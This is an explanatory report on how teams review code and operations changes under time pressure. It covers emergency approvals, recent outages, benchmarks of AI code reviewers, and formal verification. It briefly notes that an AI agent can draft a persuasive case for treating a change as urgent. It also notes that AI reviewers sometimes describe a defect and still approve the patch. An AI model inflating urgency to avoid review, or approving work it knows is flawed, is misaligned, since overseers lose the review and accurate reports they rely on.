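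The third step is still a review, but a short one, because reviewing prolongs the outage. Suppose the outage costs $5,000 an hour, and keep the earlier figures of one faulty draft in ten and a 60% detection rate. A ten-minute review then costs about $833 in extra downtime, so it pays for itself only if an escaped error would do more than about $13,900 of harm, the equivalent of nearly three more hours of outage. For a two-minute review, that threshold falls to about $2,800, assuming it finds as many errors, which it probably wouldn't. The second person should therefore ignore style and look for commands that could make things much worse, such as those that delete data or target the wrong server.

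A review after an emergency fix can find problems the fix introduced. For example, an engineer restoring a shop's payments at night might open a database to connections from anywhere. The database could stay open for a year if nobody checked, but a review two days later could limit the exposure to two days.

### When the emergency becomes routine

If normal approval takes two days and emergency approval takes 20 minutes, people with deadlines will find reasons to call their changes urgent. The first few may be justified, but when nothing goes wrong, people begin to request emergency approval for weaker reasons. AI may speed this up, because an agent can draft both the fix and a convincing explanation of why it can't wait.

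A team may forget to renew a security certificate that expires on the same date every year, so each year someone installs the new one as an emergency. The change is urgent by then, but the team could have reviewed it a month earlier.

This failure is easier to see in the totals than in any single record. If 5% of changes were emergencies in January and 30% in June, either the systems have become much less stable or the team has stopped applying its criteria for emergencies. Repeated emergencies of the same kind and unclosed follow-up checks are also signs. The best remedy may be to speed up normal review, since stricter rules for emergencies would leave people with the same two-day wait.

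### An experiment on urgency

In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling a code change as urgent affects how carefully people read it. Thirty-seven students, most of them at graduate level, each reviewed six fixes for a Java charting program while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers labelled each fix as high or low priority and named either a senior or a junior developer as its author. The labels varied between students, so the same fix could be high priority for one and low priority for another.

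Students spent longer on the urgent fixes than on the others, averaging 449 seconds compared with 406, and their eyes rested on the material for 271 seconds compared with 236. They also rated the overall quality of the urgent fixes higher, although the code was the same. They accepted 56% of the urgent fixes and 50% of the others, and judged 70% of the urgent fixes correctly compared with 63% of the others, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

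The paper's description of its methods contradicts itself. According to one passage, each participant had two bug-fixing tasks, with help from either a colleague or GitHub Copilot, and a figure caption compares those two kinds of help. The rest of the paper describes six review tasks, and its 222 sets of ratings match six reviews by each of 37 people. The passage probably comes from a different study. The results for urgency still make sense without it, but the mistake is a reason to be more cautious about the details.

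The differences in time and quality ratings are barely statistically significant, and the researchers compared about a dozen measures, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of urgency on approval. With roughly 111 reviews under each label, the true difference in acceptance could be anything from about 7 percentage points lower for urgent fixes to 19 points higher.

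More importantly, every student had ten minutes per fix, whatever the label. The experiment tested what people do when a change seems important, not what they do when they have too little time. It gives some reason to think importance alone makes people look longer. If so, rushed reviews come mainly from queues and deadlines, and a team won't fix them by telling reviewers a change matters.

The eye tracking also showed that students paid more attention to the tests when a fix was urgent, and to the changed code itself when it was routine. If professionals do the same during an outage, they will rely most on the tests when they are least likely to have run all of them. Most of the students (68%) said that urgency didn't affect their decisions, so asking reviewers may not reveal such a shift.

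### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large systems failed within a week. Microsoft's office services went down worldwide on the 12th, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for over four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages soon afterwards. No published evidence ties any of these failures to AI-written code.

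In the two largest cases, a routine change set off the trouble. Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that an earlier upgrade to Microsoft's network had introduced a fault that stayed hidden until a later change exposed it. At the FAA, a router that a contractor was replacing began flooding others with traffic, and the backup communications ran on the same network. A careful reviewer might still have approved the router change, because the weakness was in the design of the surrounding network.

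The possible link to AI is less direct. AI has made it much faster to find security flaws, and each flaw creates pressure to install a fix, or patch. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton attributed the NSA outage to maintenance involving PHP, a programming language, and said that organisations are patching and upgrading faster because of advances in computing. The NSA's own statement, quoted in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026), mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance".

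Three anonymous sources made a stronger claim in a Washington Sun report, relayed by *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Describing private talks with members of Congress, they said that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Clayton was more general in public, calling the events "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (*As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both accounts could be true of the NSA, since a team can schedule maintenance and still prepare it in a hurry, but neither shows that anyone skipped a review.

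The rise in patches is large enough to strain a careful team. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Spending ten minutes reading about each flaw would take 233 hours instead of 28. No customer spends quite that long, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and few organisations use all of the affected products. But a team that used to look up every fix relevant to its servers may now have to choose which ones to study.

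Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime, as DiMolfetta reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026). Leaving a known flaw open is also risky, so delaying every fix isn't clearly better. A team can first install a patch on a few unimportant machines, watch them for an hour or a day, then patch the rest. Advance notice of big upgrades would also let customers set aside time to check them, and Matishak reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants software companies to provide it.

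## How well tests and AI reviewers replace a person

A team that can't read every draft can leave part of the checking to tests, tools that analyse a draft without running it, or an AI reviewer that comments as a colleague would. Nearly all the evidence on how much these checks find comes from program code. These checks probably find less in operations work, where many scripts have no tests and depend on unwritten rules.

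### 1,800 changes that contain a known bug

CRBugBench is a benchmark from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University for testing AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues built it from 1,800 pull requests, each containing a bug that people had confirmed.

Of these pull requests, 1,000 came from 98 open-source projects. In half of those, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before merging. In the other half, the bug was merged into the shared code, and someone reported and fixed it later. The researchers traced these later bugs by finding which pull request had last changed the lines that the fix repaired. This method can wrongly select a harmless cleanup that only moved the bug, so a language model checked each match. The researchers also examined 40 of these bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real and possible for a reviewer to find. The other 800 pull requests came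 from two private code bases at one large company.

Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, the proposed change and its description, but no hint that there was a bug. It listed its findings, most serious first. Three language models then voted on whether any finding described the known bug, and their verdicts closely matched those of the researchers on a sample of 40 reviews. The main score, shown in the table for the open-source projects, is the share of bugs that appear in the top five findings.

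| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found later | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Opus 5 had the best score. More capable models have come out since July, so today's best reviewers probably find more.

A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. If one draft in ten contains an error, as in the earlier examples, the review is worth its cost when a missed error would do more than about $41 of harm. If a person paid $80 an hour then spends five minutes going through the findings, that threshold rises to about $134, still well below the $333 for a 15-minute human review.

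### Why the scores can't rank AI against people

Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the open-source bugs, compared with 71.9% for the best agent. But people scored 50% only because the set was built with half its bugs from those reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed. With 900 caught bugs and 100 missed ones, people would have scored 90%. The 82.1% reported for people and AI combined also depends on this split, since it is the average of 100% on the caught half and 64.2% on the missed half.

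The set also leaves out every bug that people missed, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding one. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) suggests that this could matter, because although ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, about 40% of the extra problems it raised were meaningful.

The 64.2% score is the most informative, because those bugs had already got past whatever checks the projects used. It is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but weaker evidence for removing the human one, since Opus 5 also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

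The score also doesn't account for false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the benchmark records only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could be real bugs or false alarms, and somebody has to check them. If only the top finding counts, the score drops to 42%.

### Where AI reviewers miss bugs

Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed code with tests and settings, and on changes meant to fix another bug. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or a trial run. That is roughly the difference between finding 72% of bugs and finding 50%.

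The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps ran any code.

Sometimes the text around the code misled the AI reviewers. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the description of the change. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. If the administrator's log script came with the description "deletes old application logs and nothing else", an AI reviewer might accept that too.

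Yang and colleagues write that performance dropped by "up to 25.5%" on the private code. They probably mean percentage points, because they use a percent sign for gains in points elsewhere. With a drop that large, a reviewer that finds 70% of open-source bugs would find 44.5% of the private ones, or about 52% if the drop is relative. One reason is that 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, though this accounted for just a fifth of the gap. The models also can't have seen the private code in training.

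An operations team's scripts depend heavily on private knowledge, so the lower scores are probably a better guide for them. Human review is worth more when automated checks catch fewer errors. In the earlier cost example, if automated checks catch 70% of errors, a person's review pays off only when an escaped error does at least $1,111 of harm. If they catch 45%, the threshold is $606.

### Wrong patches that had passed their tests

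In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that ordinary tests had missed. They used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed a standard benchmark's tests. After applying stronger tests and rechecking every result, the researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run their own tests.

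Every combination of model and effort approved at least 45% of the wrong patches. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, approving 25 of the 55, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 at low effort approved 43. The reviewers rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct patches.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches that have passed their tests, and 167 of them are wrong, about the share of Django patches that the stronger tests reject. At the rates in this experiment, Opus 5.5 at high effort would reject 91 of the wrong patches and approve the other 76. It would also reject 48 correct ones. Correct patches would rise from 83% of those received to 91% of those approved.

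The true error rate may be lower, because it isn't certain that all 55 patches were wrong. For 32 of them, an AI model judged that the original request didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checks. It judged that the request clearly required the behaviour for only six, and Opus 5.5 approved just one of those six at medium or high effort. In 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches, the reviewer described the defect but approved the patch anyway. Some of these decisions may be defensible, but when an AI reviewer has to guess what the request requires, the requester could tell it.

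Shen develops Trust My Bot, an agent tool that uses AI review to decide which changes go through, and Zhang is a member of the project. They would presumably prefer AI review to look reliable, so their interests don't explain the poor results. Wang declares no competing interests. Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which the authors then reviewed. The authors publicly registered their plan for the Opus 5.5 part beforehand, but not for the other two models.

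### Why a second model may miss the same bug

Monperrus suggests having several agents check each change, which works best if the agents make different mistakes. If three reviewers each found 57% of the bugs and their misses were independent, together they would find 92%.

Yang and colleagues' results were far below that. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the open-source bugs in a single review. When an agent combined three of its reviews into one list, the score rose to 60.8%. Combining reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave 59.8%. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list raised its score by about five points at a similar cost to a single review. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often the models missed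 the same bugs.

The patch experiment shows more directly how often two AI reviewers catch the same errors, though only for models from one company. Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27, with 22 in common. If their decisions had been statistically independent, they would have had about 14 in common. Using both would have stopped 34 wrong patches, only five more than Opus 5.5 alone.

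Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they may miss the same mistakes. They also work from the same misleading description and lack the same local facts. A second model is therefore more likely to catch a reversed date condition than to recognize that one folder holds audit records. Giving the first model the company's retention rules would help more with the audit problem than adding a second model.

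### AI comments in front of a human reviewer

Many teams use AI review to help a human reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 experienced developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers worked without help in a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the rest, the researchers gave them a complete list of the planted problems and said an AI had written it.

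With ChatGPT's review, the developers reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. With or without ChatGPT, they found a median of half the planted problems, which were generally more serious. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned. Even the complete list saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

The experiment used GPT-4, whose reviews listed only 42% of the planted problems on average. A current model would probably point people to more of the serious ones. But a better AI reviewer could also make people less inclined to look elsewhere, which matters most for problems it can't detect. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after people have submitted their own comments. The administrator could write down which folders must be kept before she opens the AI's comments on her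 script.

### Merge rates

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from projects that use coding agents. When only AI reviewers had commented, 45.20% of the pull requests were merged (127 of 281), compared with 68.37% when only people had commented (804 of 1,176). The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them.

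That may be good advice, but merge rates don't measure the quality of a review. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a higher merge rate than one who correctly stopped bad changes. People may also have left no comments because they had no interest in the change, in which case it would probably not have been merged whatever the AI wrote.

The researchers blame unhelpful AI comments for part of the gap. They searched the comments on the 98 AI-reviewed changes that people closed without merging, looking for keywords on topics such as crashes, security and performance, and found few in most of them. But they didn't search the comments on the 127 AI-reviewed changes that were merged, so those comments may have been just as unhelpful.

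### What each automated check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open for the log script |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The draft gave the expected result in the cases somebody tried | Cases nobody tried, such as a variable with no value |
| Static analysis | The tool found none of the problems it looks for in the text | Whether this is the right folder |
| Dry run | What the command would do with these files, this account and these settings | What it would do under cron |
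| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Whether that property is what the team needs |

Tests can be weaker than they look. People had screened the tests in the patch experiment's benchmark for fairness, but Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of the 14,446 agent-written patches that passed them failed stronger tests.

Static analysis examines code without running it. ShellCheck, a free tool for shell scripts, would flag the unquoted `$LOG_DIR` in the nightly clean-up command every time, however many scripts it had already checked that day. Teams have relied on such tools since long before AI reviewers existed. Google added an analyser called FindBugs to its review process, which led developers to fix over 1,000 issues, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). People still had to judge whether a change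 met its requirements and how it would affect other systems.

Formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than testing, because it covers all possible inputs of a certain kind instead of a sample. It used to be too expensive for almost everyone, as Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, but AI is now changing that. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A small separate program checks each proof and rejects wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, as a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) explains.

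The guarantee is narrow, though. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that certain parts of the libraries don't crash on inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one kind of computer. Software can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors, which it calls logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. The log script, for example, deletes the audit records without printing any error.

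To rule out a logic bug, someone has to state the rule the program must follow. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the point holds. The rule for a compression program is easy to state, since decompressing a file must return the original. "Delete only what we no longer need" is much harder to state precisely, because someone has to define what the organization needs.

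### Project C2

AWS is trying to have AI work out for itself the rules that software should follow. On 30 November 2026, it announced Project C2, a bug-finding service that it has opened to a limited number of customers. *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that infers what the software is meant to do from its code and documentation, then tries to prove that the code does this. If the proof fails, the system either revises that inference or reports a bug, with a test that reproduces it.

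The method works well for bugs that depend on timing, which human reviewers and ordinary tests often miss. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of three machines agreeing on a value, where the steps of a single round can happen in over 90,000 different orders. One bug the method found was in a data store shared by several servers. A server that had lost its role as leader could keep acting on outdated information, so a system meant to have one payment processor might end up with two and charge customers twice.

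AWS has found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects this way. Tests that reproduce the bugs make these findings easier to confirm than an AI reviewer's opinion. But the count doesn't show how many bugs remain, and AWS has a commercial interest in the service.

C2's weak point for operations work is that it infers what the code is meant to do. If neither the code nor the documentation mentions the one-year rule for audit records, C2 cannot infer it, and could even prove that the script correctly deletes every log older than 30 days. Proof is more dependable where people have already written the rules down. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), Cook says that AWS spent ten years proving properties of its most critical security components, and can now run the same tools on changes that agents make to them.

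### When the same AI writes the change and its tests

Suppose the administrator asks an agent for the log script and some tests. The agent creates a folder with a few old and new log files, runs the script and checks that it removed only the old ones, and all the tests pass.

These tests are useful because they would catch an error such as a reversed date condition, which would make the script remove the wrong files. But the agent assumed that the real folder contains only logs, and it relied on that assumption both to write the script and to fill the test folder. The tests therefore can't reveal whether the assumption is wrong. There seems to be no direct measurement of how often an agent's tests share its mistakes.

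Someone who knows the server can add the missing test case in a minute by putting an old audit file in the test folder and checking that it isn't deleted. If nobody remembers the audit records, the agent can build the test folder from a list of the real files on the server. The administrator may then notice the word "audit" among the deletions, as she might in a dry run.

### What these checks leave to a person

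A person still has to decide whether the request was right. Suppose a disk is filling up, and an administrator asks for a script that deletes logs older than 30 days. If the disk is filling up because someone left debug logging on and the application now writes 20 GB a day, the script won't help much, because most of the new logs aren't 30 days old yet. It could still pass every test, since it does what the administrator asked for.

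Somebody also has to know what the local system needs. Yang and colleagues advise teams to give AI reviewers written project knowledge, but a new contract may require the company to keep another set of files, and the tools can't check for that until someone adds the requirement.

Some risk remains after all the checks. On a Friday evening, the administrator may have to choose between running the script without a tested backup and letting the disk fill up over the weekend. An AI can estimate how likely each problem is, but someone with authority over the system has to decide which risk to take and answer for the result. Yang and colleagues would let agents work without human review only on narrow, low-stakes changes. The administrator could leave the quoting and the date condition to ShellCheck, the tests and an AI reviewer, and spend her own ten minutes checking the list of files the script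 would delete.
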